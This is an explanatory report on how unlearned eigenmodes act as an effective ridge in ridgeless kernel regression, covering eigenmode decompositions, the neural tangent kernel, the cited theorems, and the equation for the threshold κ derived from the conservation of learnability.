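# The effective ridge in ridgeless kernel regression: how unlearned features regularise a model that fits its data exactly

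## What are kernel regression, the ridge penalty and a kernel's eigenmodes?

Kernel ridge regression estimates an unknown function from a finite set of examples. It predicts the value at a new input by comparing that input with every training input using a similarity function, the kernel. A penalty called the ridge, whose strength the user sets, keeps the estimate smooth. When the ridge is zero, the method is called ridgeless regression, and the estimate passes exactly through every training label, including any that are wrong. Even then, a penalty called the effective ridge remains. It comes from the many components of the function that the examples are too few to determine.

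Statisticians have long treated an exact fit as a fault. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a statement from a popular reference work that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The reasoning is that labels contain noise, and a model that fits every label exactly will carry the noise into its predictions. Related theorems in statistical learning theory guarantee that error on the training data is close to error on new data if the class of models has limited capacity, meaning limited freedom to fit arbitrary labels.

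Large neural networks have far more parameters than training examples and do not fit this picture. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones and found that ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. The capacity of these networks is therefore large. Yet when trained on the true labels, the same networks had low error on both training and new images, and turning off the usual safeguards against overfitting reduced their accuracy only slightly.

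The effect also occurs without neural networks. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning (2018)* reports kernel classifiers that had zero training error and still performed well on new data, across six real datasets and two synthetic ones. Belkin's later survey describes the hardest version of the test, in which the experimenters replaced a fraction q of the labels with random ones in both the training and test sets, and let a kernel machine fit all the corrupted training labels. In a two-class problem, any classifier is then wrong on at least q/2 of the test examples. With the Laplace kernel, test error stayed very close to the best achievable value even at 80% corruption. In the two-class case at that level, the lowest achievable error is 40% and random guessing gives 50%. To be both correct and informative, a general bound on the gap between training and test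 error would have to fall between those two values, and no known bound is that tight.

Sometimes kernel regression predicts best with no ridge penalty, when it fits the training data exactly. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) ran kernel ridge regression on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, using nine penalty strengths from 0 to 1.28. For virtually all pairs, the error on new digits was lowest with no penalty. MNIST has few wrong labels, so this is better evidence about exact fitting than about fitting noise. Belkin also points out that in certain models some penalty is provably better than none.

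Sterkenburg and his co-authors object to the popular explanation that the training method picks the simplest of the many functions that fit the data. They argue that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction, so the word "simplicity" is used in place of an argument. There is less need to appeal to simplicity in kernel regression, because the method has an explicit formula and one can try to calculate its error.

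### The regression formula

Let n training inputs x_1, …, x_n come independently from some distribution p. Each has a label y_j = f(x_j) + noise, where f is the target function and the noise has mean zero and variance ε². A kernel K(x, x') assigns a number to every pair of inputs. The Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x'|), for instance, equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel ridge regression then predicts

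f̂(x) = k(x) (K_n + δI)⁻¹ y

Here k(x) is the row of n similarities between x and the training inputs, K_n is the n-by-n kernel matrix of similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, y is the column of labels, and δ ≥ 0 is the explicit ridge. The same f̂ is the function that minimises

Σ_j (f̂(x_j) − y_j)² + δ‖f̂‖²

where ‖f̂‖ is a norm that comes with the kernel and grows as the function gets rougher. A larger δ buys smoothness at the cost of a looser fit.

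At δ = 0 the prediction becomes f̂(x) = k(x) K_n⁻¹ y, provided the kernel matrix K_n is invertible. If x is the training input x_j, then k(x) is row j of K_n. Multiplying that row by K_n⁻¹ gives a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so the prediction is exactly y_j. Infinitely many functions fit the training data exactly, and the limit δ → 0 selects the one with the smallest norm (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020, *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*). Ridgeless regression is therefore also called minimum-norm interpolation.

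Test error is the squared difference between the prediction and a fresh, noisy label, averaged over new inputs, the noise and possible training sets. It equals the average of ‖f − f̂‖² plus ε², so no method can get below ε². Here ‖·‖² is the mean square over the input distribution, not the kernel norm used in the penalty. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) includes the noise in test error, as does this report unless stated otherwise. Canatar and his co-authors leave it out, so their curves are lower by ε².

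### The link to neural networks

Kernel regression matters for neural networks because of the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For two inputs, the NTK multiplies the derivatives of the network's two outputs with respect to each weight, then adds up these products over all the weights. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a small change to the weights tends to move both outputs together. When gradient descent in tiny steps reduces the squared error, the kernel determines how a correction at one training example changes the output at every other input. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that as the network's width goes to infinity, the kernel settles to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. With a constant kernel, training forever gives k(x) K_n⁻¹ y, which is ridgeless regression with the NTK. The random starting weights add another term, which vanishes if you average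 over many starts or subtract the network's initial output, as Simon's group did in its experiments. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves the equivalence for sufficiently wide networks with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. The equivalence depends on conditions that practical training often breaks. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists, among others, an infinitesimal learning rate and weights that hardly move from their starting values.

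### Eigenmodes

The matrix formula is exact but opaque, because it depends on the particular n inputs. A change of coordinates makes it readable. For a given kernel and input distribution there are special functions φ_i that satisfy

∫ K(x, x') φ_i(x') p(x') dx' = λ_i φ_i(x)

In words: average φ_i over all inputs, weighting each by its similarity to x, and the result is φ_i(x) again, multiplied by a number λ_i ≥ 0. These functions are the kernel's eigenmodes and the λ_i are its eigenvalues, listed from the largest down. The modes are orthonormal, meaning that the average of φ_i² is 1 and the average of φ_i φ_j is 0 for different modes. Mercer's theorem rebuilds the kernel from them:

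K(x, x') = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x')

The modes depend on both the kernel and the input distribution, so the same kernel will generally have different modes on a different kind of data.

A kernel's modes are easiest to picture for points spread evenly around a circle. If the kernel depends only on the angle between two points, its modes are the constant 1 and the waves √2 cos(kθ) and √2 sin(kθ) for k = 1, 2, 3, .... Averaging a wave over nearby points keeps its shape but lowers its height. Slow waves lose little height, while the crests and troughs of fast waves cancel, so eigenvalues tend to fall with frequency. Simon and colleagues found this pattern for the NTK of a network with four hidden layers, apart from a few near exceptions at high frequencies. On a sphere, the modes are polynomials in the coordinates, and low-degree polynomials correspond to slow waves. For photographs, nobody can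 write the modes down, so researchers estimate them numerically, as Simon's group did with about 10,000 images.

Intuitively, the modes with high eigenvalues on any domain are those that map "similar" points to similar values (Simon, 2021, *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*).

Because the modes form a complete set of coordinates, any reasonable target splits into them:

f(x) = Σ_i v_i φ_i(x)

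The coefficient v_i is the average of f(x) φ_i(x) over the inputs. The squared kernel norm of f is ‖f‖² = Σ_i v_i²/λ_i, so a component of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenvalue is smaller.

For example, consider an invented kernel on the circle whose eigenvalue is 1 for the constant function and 1/k² for the sine and cosine waves of frequency k. Suppose the target is the sum of a slow wave (k = 1) with coefficient 1 and a ripple (k = 10) with coefficient 0.5. The ripple accounts for a fifth of the target's mean square, but it adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the squared norm, while the slow wave adds 1.

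### What a ridge does when data are plentiful

With many noisy examples and a substantial ridge, these coordinates give a simple answer, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive in a few lines. (They work with Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method whose average prediction is the same regression formula, with the assumed noise variance in place of δ.) When n is large, the sum of squared errors over the examples is close to n times its average over the whole distribution. Write f̂_i for the coefficients of the estimate. Apart from a constant due to the noise, the quantity to minimise is then

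n Σ_i (v_i − f̂_i)² + δ Σ_i f̂_i²/λ_i

No term mixes two modes, so each can be minimised separately. Setting the derivative with respect to f̂_i to zero gives

f̂_i = v_i · λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n)

The regression recovers mode i with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how the mode's eigenvalue λ_i compares with δ/n. It recovers modes with eigenvalues far above δ/n almost fully and those far below it hardly at all. In the invented example, 1,000 examples and δ = 10 give δ/n = 0.01. The regression then recovers the slow wave at 99% of its true height and the ripple at 50%, and it would recover a wave of frequency 100 at about 1%. More data lowers δ/n, so the regression can recover faster waves. Rasmussen and Williams mention 1999 work by Ferrari Trecate and colleagues, who approximated the performance of one such regression by keeping only the first m modes, with m chosen so that λ_m is about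 δ/n.

*Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025), a review that derives the same formula using methods from physics, notes that even where the approximation works, it ignores the variation that comes from drawing one training set instead of another. According to the review, the approximation can be trusted only when the typical squared error of the prediction is much smaller than the ridge.

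### What goes wrong at zero ridge

At δ = 0 that condition can never hold, and the weight λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n) is 1 for every mode with a nonzero eigenvalue, whatever n is. The formula then breaks down. As *Learning curves for deep neural networks* (Cohen, Malka and Ringel, 2020) points out, it implies perfect knowledge of the target from a single data point.

The true answer for a single data point is easy to work out. With n = 1 and no ridge, the regression formula reduces to

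f̂(x) = y_1 K(x, x_1)/K(x_1, x_1)

With one training example, the prediction is a single bump around x_1, scaled to pass through its label. If the target on the circle is a single mode φ_i without noise, the bump's component along φ_i, averaged over the possible positions of x_1, is λ_i/Σ_j λ_j. This is the fraction of the target that the prediction recovers. For the invented kernel, the eigenvalues sum to 1 + π²/3, or about 4.29, so one example recovers 23% of the slow wave and 0.2% of the ripple, whereas the plentiful-data formula gives 100% for both.

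The step that fails is replacing a sum over examples with an average over the whole distribution. That average is zero only if the estimate matches the target everywhere, whereas a sum over one example is zero for any function that passes through that example. The difference hardly matters with a sizeable ridge and plenty of data, but it is crucial without a ridge, as in infinitely wide networks trained to zero error.

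The one-example answer has a telling form, however. It can be written λ_i/(λ_i + S), where S is the sum of all the other eigenvalues. This is the plentiful-data formula again, with the rest of the spectrum standing where δ/n used to be. The 2025 review notes that more advanced approximations, which do hold at vanishing ridge, also end up with the old formula and an effective ridge in it. In general, then, mode i comes back with an average weight

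L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

L_i is the mode's learnability. The threshold κ is the same for all modes. It is close to δ/n when data are plentiful and the ridge is substantial, and it stays above zero at δ = 0 as long as the kernel has more than n modes with nonzero eigenvalues. The effective ridge is nκ, which has the same units as δ.

The symbols follow Simon and colleagues. Canatar and colleagues use λ for the ridge, and their κ is n times larger than the one here, so it is easy to make mistakes when comparing formulas.

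| Symbol | Meaning | Notation in Canatar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of training examples | P |
| δ | explicit ridge, added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix | λ |
| λ_i | eigenvalue of mode i | η_ρ |
| v_i | coefficient of the target along mode i | √η_ρ · w̄_ρ |
| κ | threshold between learned and unlearned modes | κ/P |
| L_i | learnability of mode i, from 0 to 1 | Pη_ρ/(Pη_ρ + κ) |

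## Why do directions the model cannot learn act like a ridge penalty?

With one training example, the sum of the other eigenvalues stood where a ridge would stand. With n examples the same thing happens inside the kernel matrix, and you can see it by cutting the list of eigenmodes in two. Call the m modes with the largest eigenvalues strong and all the others weak. The kernel is a sum over modes, so the kernel matrix is a sum of two matrices:

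K_n = K_strong + K_weak

The entry of K_weak in row j and column l is

Σ_{i>m} λ_i φ_i(x_j) φ_i(x_l)

An explicit ridge adds a constant to the diagonal of K_n. If K_weak is close to a constant times the identity matrix, the weak modes do roughly the same without an explicit ridge.

### A worked example

Take an invented kernel with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.001, trained on n = 100 examples with δ = 0. The cut falls between the two groups. Suppose that the values of the modes at the training inputs behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (Real modes are never fully independent, because they are all functions of the same input.)

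The diagonal entry for example j is Σ λ_i φ_i(x_j)² over the weak modes. Each φ_i² averages 1 over the inputs, so the entry's average is the sum of the weak eigenvalues, called the tail sum, which here is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Each mode contributes only a small part of the entry, so the fluctuations of the 10,000 terms largely cancel. If the mode values are Gaussian, a diagonal entry typically lies within about 0.14 of 10.

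An off-diagonal entry is a sum of terms λ_i φ_i(x_j) φ_i(x_l), where x_j and x_l are different inputs. These terms are negative as often as positive, so they average to zero. The mean square of the sum is exactly Σ λ_i², since orthonormality removes every cross term. The typical size of an off-diagonal entry is therefore √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, a hundredth of the diagonal.

The off-diagonal entries of K_weak are small, but there are 9,900 of them, so together they can still matter. The eigenvalues of K_weak capture their joint effect. There are 100, one for each example, and they are different from the kernel's eigenvalues λ_i. Each is the factor by which K_weak multiplies one particular pattern of labels across the training set. A constant times the identity multiplies every pattern by the same factor, so K_weak is close to that form if its eigenvalues are nearly equal. For N weak modes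 of equal eigenvalue with tail sum S, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory places nearly all the eigenvalues of K_weak between S(1 − √(n/N))² and S(1 + √(n/N))². With S = 10 and n/N = 1/100, that range is 8.1 to 12.1, so K_weak is 10 times the identity to within about 20%.

If 100 modes of eigenvalue 0.1 replace the 10,000 weak modes, the tail sum is still 10, but n/N is now 1. The eigenvalues of the tail's kernel matrix then run from about 0 to 40.

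| | Long tail | Short tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weak modes | 10,000 | 100 |
| Eigenvalue of each | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Tail sum | 10 | 10 |
| Typical off-diagonal entry of K_weak | 0.1 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues of K_weak | about 8.1 to 12.1 | about 0 to 40 |

The short tail does not act like a ridge because it penalises label patterns unevenly. Some receive four times the average penalty and others almost none. Inverting the kernel matrix magnifies the patterns that receive almost none, so if they contain noise, the predictions amplify it.

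### From the identity matrix to a ridge

With the long tail, one can put S·I in place of K_weak in the regression formula:

f̂(x) ≈ k(x) (K_strong + (δ + S) I)⁻¹ y

The tail sum has joined the explicit ridge. When δ = 0 the strong modes still meet a penalty of about 10, and the plentiful-data formula, with 10 in place of δ, gives a recovery of roughly nine-tenths for each of them. (The exact ridge differs slightly from the tail sum, as the next section shows.)

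The same result follows from the norm, without inverting any matrix, and this route makes it clearer where the penalty comes from. Write the smallest-norm function that fits every label as g + h, where g uses only strong modes and h only weak ones. The squared norm is then ‖g‖² + ‖h‖². Whatever g leaves unexplained at the training inputs, the residuals r_j = y_j − g(x_j), h must supply. The cheapest h that does so has squared norm rᵀ K_weak⁻¹ r, which is about Σ r_j²/S when K_weak is close to S·I. So g minimises

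‖g‖² + (1/S) Σ_j (y_j − g(x_j))²

Multiplying by S gives the ridge regression objective from the previous section, with the strong modes as the kernel and S as the ridge. The strong part of the model can therefore miss labels, even though the whole model fits every label exactly. In the example, using the weak modes to correct a miss of size 1 at one training input adds only 1/10 to the squared norm, and changing the strong part to fit an outlying label would usually add more. Cohen, Malka and Ringel also derive a kernel without the weak modes, using a different method.

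The correction h has to do its work at the training inputs without spoiling the predictions elsewhere. At x_j it equals r_j. At a new input x it is about Σ_j K_weak(x, x_j) r_j / S, where K_weak(x, x_j) is the same weak-mode sum taken between x and x_j. Each of these similarities is small and random in sign. Working out the mean square over new inputs gives the mean square of the residuals times

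n · Σ λ_i² / (Σ λ_i)²

with both sums over the weak modes. For the long tail this factor is 100 × 0.01/100, or 1%. If the residuals have a typical size of 1, then h has height 1 at the training inputs and a typical height of 0.1 everywhere else. It is a set of narrow spikes, one on each example.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in ordinary linear regression with more features than examples. Adding features lets the minimum-norm solution spread over more coefficients, so its norm falls and it fits less noise. One of the paper's models has the same long-tail structure. A few hidden variables determine the label, but the regression uses only a large number of features, each a mixture of the hidden variables plus its own random noise. As the number of features grows, the fit approaches a ridge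 regression on the hidden variables. In that model, the lowest error at large numbers of features comes with no explicit ridge. The ridge supplied by the tail is not guaranteed to be the best one, however. When all features have equal variance, Hastie and colleagues find that a well-chosen explicit ridge always beats the minimum-norm fit.

### How many weak modes it takes

The factor that governs the spikes contains a useful count. Define

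R = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

with both sums over the weak modes. For N equal eigenvalues R is N, and for unequal ones it is smaller, because a few large eigenvalues dominate the sum. R is therefore the effective number of weak directions: 10,000 for the long tail and 100 for the short one. The spikes contribute n/R of the residuals' mean square, and for equal eigenvalues the Marchenko–Pastur range depends on n/R too. Both effects call for the same condition: the tail must have far more effective directions than there are examples.

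Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, take R from 2020 work by Bartlett and colleagues, along with a second count, r, which is the tail sum divided by the largest weak eigenvalue. The two satisfy r ≤ R ≤ r². They measure how close the tail is to a ridge essentially as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K_weak, after adding any explicit ridge to both. This ratio is 1 for a perfect ridge, about 1.5 for the long tail, and enormous for the short tail. An explicit ridge of 10 would lower the short tail's ratio to about 5. Their error bound contains the square of the ratio in the part due to noise and its cube in the part due to the target.

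How far R must exceed n depends on the assumptions. Even without independence, no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is larger in size than the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the off-diagonal entries of the long tail, this bound is √(9,900 × 0.01), or almost 10, so the eigenvalues of the tail matrix could be anywhere between 0 and 20, although the true range is 8.1 to 12.1. This crude argument requires R to be well above n², as does Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. They soften the requirement by starting the count at a second cut, much deeper in the tail, where R may be larger.

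### Curved kernels in high dimension

A cut with so many directions beyond it arises naturally when the inputs have many coordinates. Liang and Rakhlin proved a result of this kind for kernels of the form K(x, x') = h(⟨x, x'⟩/d), where ⟨x, x'⟩ is the inner product of two inputs, d is the number of coordinates and h is a smooth curved function such as the exponential. They assume that d and n are of the same order and that each input is a linear mixture of independent random variables.

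Their argument uses a 2010 theorem by El Karoui about random kernel matrices. In high dimension two independent inputs are almost perpendicular, so ⟨x, x'⟩/d is close to 0, and the straight line h(0) + h'(0)·⟨x, x'⟩/d is a good approximation to h there. An input compared with itself is a different matter. The value ⟨x, x⟩/d is close to some positive number t, the average squared coordinate, and h(t) lies above the straight line by

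γ = h(t) − h(0) − h'(0) t

The kernel matrix is therefore close to a matrix of constant and linear terms plus γ times the identity. For h(u) = exp(u) and t = 1, the diagonal entries are e ≈ 2.72, of which γ contributes e − 2 ≈ 0.72. The constant and linear functions are the strong modes, and γ is the tail sum over the quadratic and higher-degree functions. There are about d²/2 quadratic functions, far more than n when n is of the order of d. A linear kernel has no tail, so its γ is 0.

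Liang and Rakhlin then bound the test error of ridgeless regression, not counting the noise in new labels, by a noise term and a target term plus a remainder that vanishes as d and n grow. The noise term is proportional to

(1/d) Σ_j s_j / (γ/β + s_j)²

where β = h'(0) and the s_j are essentially the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products among the training inputs, divided by d. With γ = 0, an eigenvalue s_j close to zero adds 1/s_j, which can be huge. With γ > 0 no eigenvalue can add more than β/(4γ). The target term pulls the other way. They evaluated the two bounds, up to constants, for d = 100 and n = 500 with three kinds of input. When the inputs varied mainly along a few directions, γ/β was 0.005, the noise bound 14.3 and the target bound 0.08. With variation spread more evenly, γ/β rose to 0.25 and then 0.75, the noise bound fell to 0.45 and 0.19, and the target bound rose to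 0.75 and 1.62. This is the familiar compromise behind any choice of ridge, except that here the data and the kernel make the choice. In simulations the true error also had a lowest point at an intermediate spread.

Their MNIST experiments, in which no penalty was best for nearly every pair of digits, used the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x'|²/d), with d = 784 pixels and roughly 10,000 training images for each pair. For 3 against 5, the test error was 6.8% of the labels' variance with no penalty, 10.1% with a penalty of 0.1 and 17.6% with a penalty of 1. In the pairs they plotted, the eigenvalues of both the kernel matrix and the pixel covariance fell quickly, which is the case in which the theorem is favourable. However, pixels are not mixtures of independent coordinates, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of γ. Labels with very little noise would need only a small ridge, whatever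 its source, so the result is compatible with the theory but does not test it sharply.

Liang and Rakhlin also describe a case where exact fitting fails. If the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, there are d equally strong linear modes and about as many examples, and the error due to noise stays large whichever bound is used.

Liu, Liao and Suykens (2021), in *Kernel regression in high dimensions*, extended the analysis to a nonzero explicit ridge. In the notation used here, the main part of their noise bound contains the two penalties only as the sum δ + γ. They also give γ for kernels that depend on distance. For exp(−|x − x'|²/d) with t = 1, their formula gives γ = 1 − 3e⁻², or about 0.59. The kernel's diagonal is 1, so more than half of each input's similarity to itself acts as a ridge.

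### Self-induced regularisation on the sphere

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) presents the cleanest theorem, which covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs. These kernels include the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. The modes are polynomials grouped by degree. About d^k/k! of them have degree k, all with the same eigenvalue, and each degree accounts for a roughly fixed share c_k of the diagonal. The diagonal of the weak part is exactly constant here because the squares of all the modes of one degree add up to the same number at every point, just as sin² + cos² equals 1 on the circle.

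Suppose that n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ. Polynomials up to degree ℓ are far fewer than the examples, and those of degree ℓ + 1 are far more numerous. The proof then has three steps:

- On the polynomials up to degree ℓ, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix grow at least as fast as n/d^ℓ, so a fixed ridge hardly shrinks them.
- The matrix of all the higher degrees approaches γ·I, where γ = c_{ℓ+1} + c_{ℓ+2} + … . The largest eigenvalue of the difference goes to zero.
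- At new inputs the higher degrees contribute a mean square of the order of n/d^(ℓ+1), which also goes to zero.

The regression therefore learns only the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree ℓ. Its error, excluding the noise in new labels, tends to the mean square of the part of the target above that degree. This holds for every explicit ridge from zero up to some constant, and no other method based on a kernel of this type does better. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call the effect self-induced regularisation and use it to explain why ridgeless regression can predict well after fitting noisy labels.

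The theorem describes a limit, and convergence to it is slow. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, there are 101 polynomials up to degree 1 and 5,049 of degree 2, only about five for each example. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of the degree-2 part of the matrix would range from about a third of their average to twice their average. If n is close to the number of polynomials of one degree, those modes form a short tail, and the error can rise to a peak.

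In *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) prove an earlier theorem that covers kernels without this symmetry. It shows that kernel ridge regression gives nearly the same function as the plentiful-data formula with δ + S in place of δ, for any δ from 0 to S. The theorem's conditions make the worked example precise. The number of strong modes must be well below n, and the tail sum divided by the largest weak eigenvalue must be well above n. The weak part must have a nearly constant diagonal, and the leading modes must not concentrate their values on a few rare inputs. The theorem does not require a gap between strong and weak eigenvalues.

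### Where the cut breaks down

Common kernels can violate the conditions on the modes. Barzilai and Shamir give the example of a Gaussian kernel on one-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Its higher modes are close to zero at most inputs and very large at a few, and the average of |φ_i|³ grows without limit as i increases. Treating such modes as independent Gaussian variables makes the kernel matrix look better behaved than it is. Their own theorem assumes much less. It requires the weak diagonal entry at any input to stay within constant factors of the tail sum, and some of its bounds don't need the lower limit. The theorem determines the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix only up to constants and logarithms, but this is enough to show the main effect. If λ_i falls like 1/(i log² i), the tail raises the smallest eigenvalue of K_n/n to at least the order of 1/(n log n), which is larger than λ_n by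 a factor of order log n.

The tail provides a weaker ridge when the eigenvalues fall faster. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) compares the tail sum with n times the first weak eigenvalue. When the ratio of the two is large, the tail acts as a strong ridge for every weak mode. The ratio grows like a logarithm for the slowly falling spectrum just described and stays near a constant for a power law. For exponentially falling eigenvalues, it shrinks like 1/n, so the tail provides almost no ridge.

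The power law is the most important case because many kernels on low-dimensional inputs have one. If λ_i = i^(−2), the effective number of directions past mode k is about 3k. For this to be much larger than the number of examples n, the cut would have to lie far beyond mode n, and then the strong modes before the cut would also outnumber the examples. On a circle, for example, waves just beyond the nth mode vary over distances similar to the gap between neighbouring training inputs, so neighbours remain similar and the off-diagonal entries of the tail's kernel matrix do not average out. The ridge also depends on where the cut is made. The tail sum is about 1/k, so cutting at n/2 gives twice the ridge that cutting at n gives. Theorists still use the cut in proofs, for example in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) and, for power-law data, in *Learning between the peaks*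 (2026). But the size of the ridge has to come from an equation that needs no cut and weights every mode by the share of it left unlearned.

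## How large is the effective ridge?

Weighting each mode by its unlearned share requires a measure of that share and a rule for the total, both of which Simon and colleagues provide. Suppose a target f has mean square 1 and the regression is trained on its noise-free labels. The learnability of f on that training set is the average of f(x)·f̂(x) over new inputs, which is the component of the prediction along f. It is 0 before the model has seen any data and 1 when the prediction contains the target in full. For eigenmode i, learnability always lies between 0 and 1, and its average over training sets is L_i.

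### A fixed total

Write u_i for the column of values that mode i takes at the training inputs, φ_i(x_1), …, φ_i(x_n). With u_i as the labels, the prediction is k(x)(K_n + δI)⁻¹u_i. By the definition of an eigenmode, the average of K(x, x_l)φ_i(x) over x is λ_i φ_i(x_l). The learnability of mode i on this training set is therefore

λ_i u_iᵀ (K_n + δI)⁻¹ u_i

Now add up all the modes. By Mercer's theorem, the matrices λ_i u_i u_iᵀ sum to K_n, so the total is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of K_n(K_n + δI)⁻¹. If μ_1, …, μ_n are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, the trace equals

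Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + δ)

At δ = 0 every term is 1 and the total is n. With a positive ridge the total is less than n. The total is the same for any other complete set of orthonormal functions, because a trace does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Simon and colleagues call this the conservation of learnability. It holds for every training set of any size, not just on average, provided the kernel matrix is invertible.

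They illustrated it on a circle of ten points, where a kernel has ten modes. They used each mode in turn as the target, keeping the training inputs the same. The ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for regression with the neural tangent kernel, and approximately for wide networks trained in the usual way, with various depths and activation functions.

With zero ridge and a fixed number of training examples, the learnabilities of all modes have a fixed sum, so if one mode's learnability rises, the combined learnability of the others must fall. Simon and colleagues prove that raising one eigenvalue cannot lower that mode's learnability or raise any other mode's. Adding a training example cannot lower any mode's learnability.

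The conservation law sharpens Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all learning algorithms perform at chance level when averaged over every possible target function. That theorem is seldom useful in practice, because almost all possible functions look like random noise. The conservation law holds for the average over a single basis. On a domain of M points, a basis has M functions, and their average learnability at zero ridge is n/M for every kernel, so a kernel designer can only choose which functions get more than the average. With 3 examples on the ten-point circle, the average is 0.3.

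A model cannot accurately predict a target with low learnability L(f). The average prediction has component L(f) along the target, so it misses at least 1 − L(f) of it, and the test error is at least (1 − L(f))². High learnability does not guarantee a low test error, because predictions can still vary from one training set to another.

### The parity function

These two facts show that some simple functions are out of reach. Let the inputs be all strings of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The parity function is 1 if the number of +1 coordinates is even and −1 if it is odd. The parity of any subset of the coordinates is defined the same way. There are 2^d subsets and 2^d inputs, and the subset parities form a basis for the functions on these inputs.

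For a kernel that does not change when both inputs are rotated together, such as the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network, the subset parities are the eigenmodes. The eigenvalue depends only on the size of the subset. Yang and Salman proved in 2019 that, for kernels of fully connected networks, the eigenvalues fall with size among the odd-sized subsets, and likewise among the even-sized ones. Suppose d is odd. Then the parity of all d coordinates has the smallest eigenvalue among the 2^(d−1) odd-sized subsets, and hence the smallest learnability. These learnabilities add up to at most n, so the smallest is at most n/2^(d−1), and

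test error ≥ (1 − n/2^(d−1))²

With d = 21 and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 0.82, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Reducing it to 0.01 takes at least 944,000 examples, or 45% of all possible inputs. Bengio and colleagues showed in 2006 that parity is exponentially hard for methods with a Gaussian kernel. Several later arguments count modes that share an eigenvalue, but these give no information about the full parity because it is the only subset of its size. The conservation law avoids this problem because it also counts modes with larger eigenvalues. The only inexact step is the claim that a smaller eigenvalue means lower learnability, which comes from the formula derived next.

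### The learnability of one mode

To see how the learnability of mode i depends on its eigenvalue, take that mode out of the kernel matrix. Write

K_n + δI = A_i + λ_i u_i u_iᵀ

where A_i contains the ridge and all the other modes. The matrix u_i u_iᵀ has rank one, and the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term has a simple formula, named after Sherman and Morrison. It gives

(K_n + δI)⁻¹ u_i = A_i⁻¹ u_i / (1 + λ_i u_iᵀ A_i⁻¹ u_i)

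which you can check by multiplying both sides by A_i + λ_i u_i u_iᵀ. Multiplying instead by λ_i u_iᵀ from the left gives the learnability of mode i on this training set:

λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), where κ_i = 1/(u_iᵀ A_i⁻¹ u_i)

The form λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i) holds exactly for any kernel and any data, but κ_i still depends on the mode and on the training set.

The approximation is to replace all the κ_i with a single number κ. Suppose that the values of mode i at the training inputs are independent of those of all the other modes, with mean 0 and variance 1. This is part of the assumption of Gaussian universality, which real modes never satisfy exactly. Under this assumption, the average of u_iᵀ A_i⁻¹ u_i is the trace of A_i⁻¹.

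Suppose also that n is large and that no handful of tiny eigenvalues dominates A_i⁻¹. Then the fluctuations around the average are small, and putting mode i back hardly changes the trace. The change is never more than one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of A_i. In the long-tail example that is about 0.12, on a trace of about 9.2. The index i then drops out, and

κ = 1/trace((K_n + δI)⁻¹)

*Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (Jacot, Simsek and colleagues, 2020) applies the same steps to a model with too few random features instead of too few examples. Its equation for the effective ridge has the same form, with the number of features in place of n. Simon and colleagues use an argument they describe as nonrigorous to show that κ is the same for every mode. They assume that one extra mode makes a negligible difference, and show that κ_i becomes κ_j after adding one mode and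 relabelling the others.

### The equation for κ

The conservation law now determines κ. For any ridge, the total learnability Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + δ) equals n − δ Σ_j 1/(μ_j + δ), and the last sum is the trace that equals 1/κ. Therefore

n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ

The equation depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues, the sample size n and the explicit ridge, and no longer on the kernel matrix. Its right-hand side decreases steadily as κ grows, so it has at most one positive solution, and it always has one when there is an explicit ridge. At zero ridge, the sum falls from p, the number of modes with nonzero eigenvalues, towards 0 as κ grows, so it equals n at some positive κ only if p is greater than n. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) derives this condition and shows that κ converges to a limit as the ridge goes to zero.

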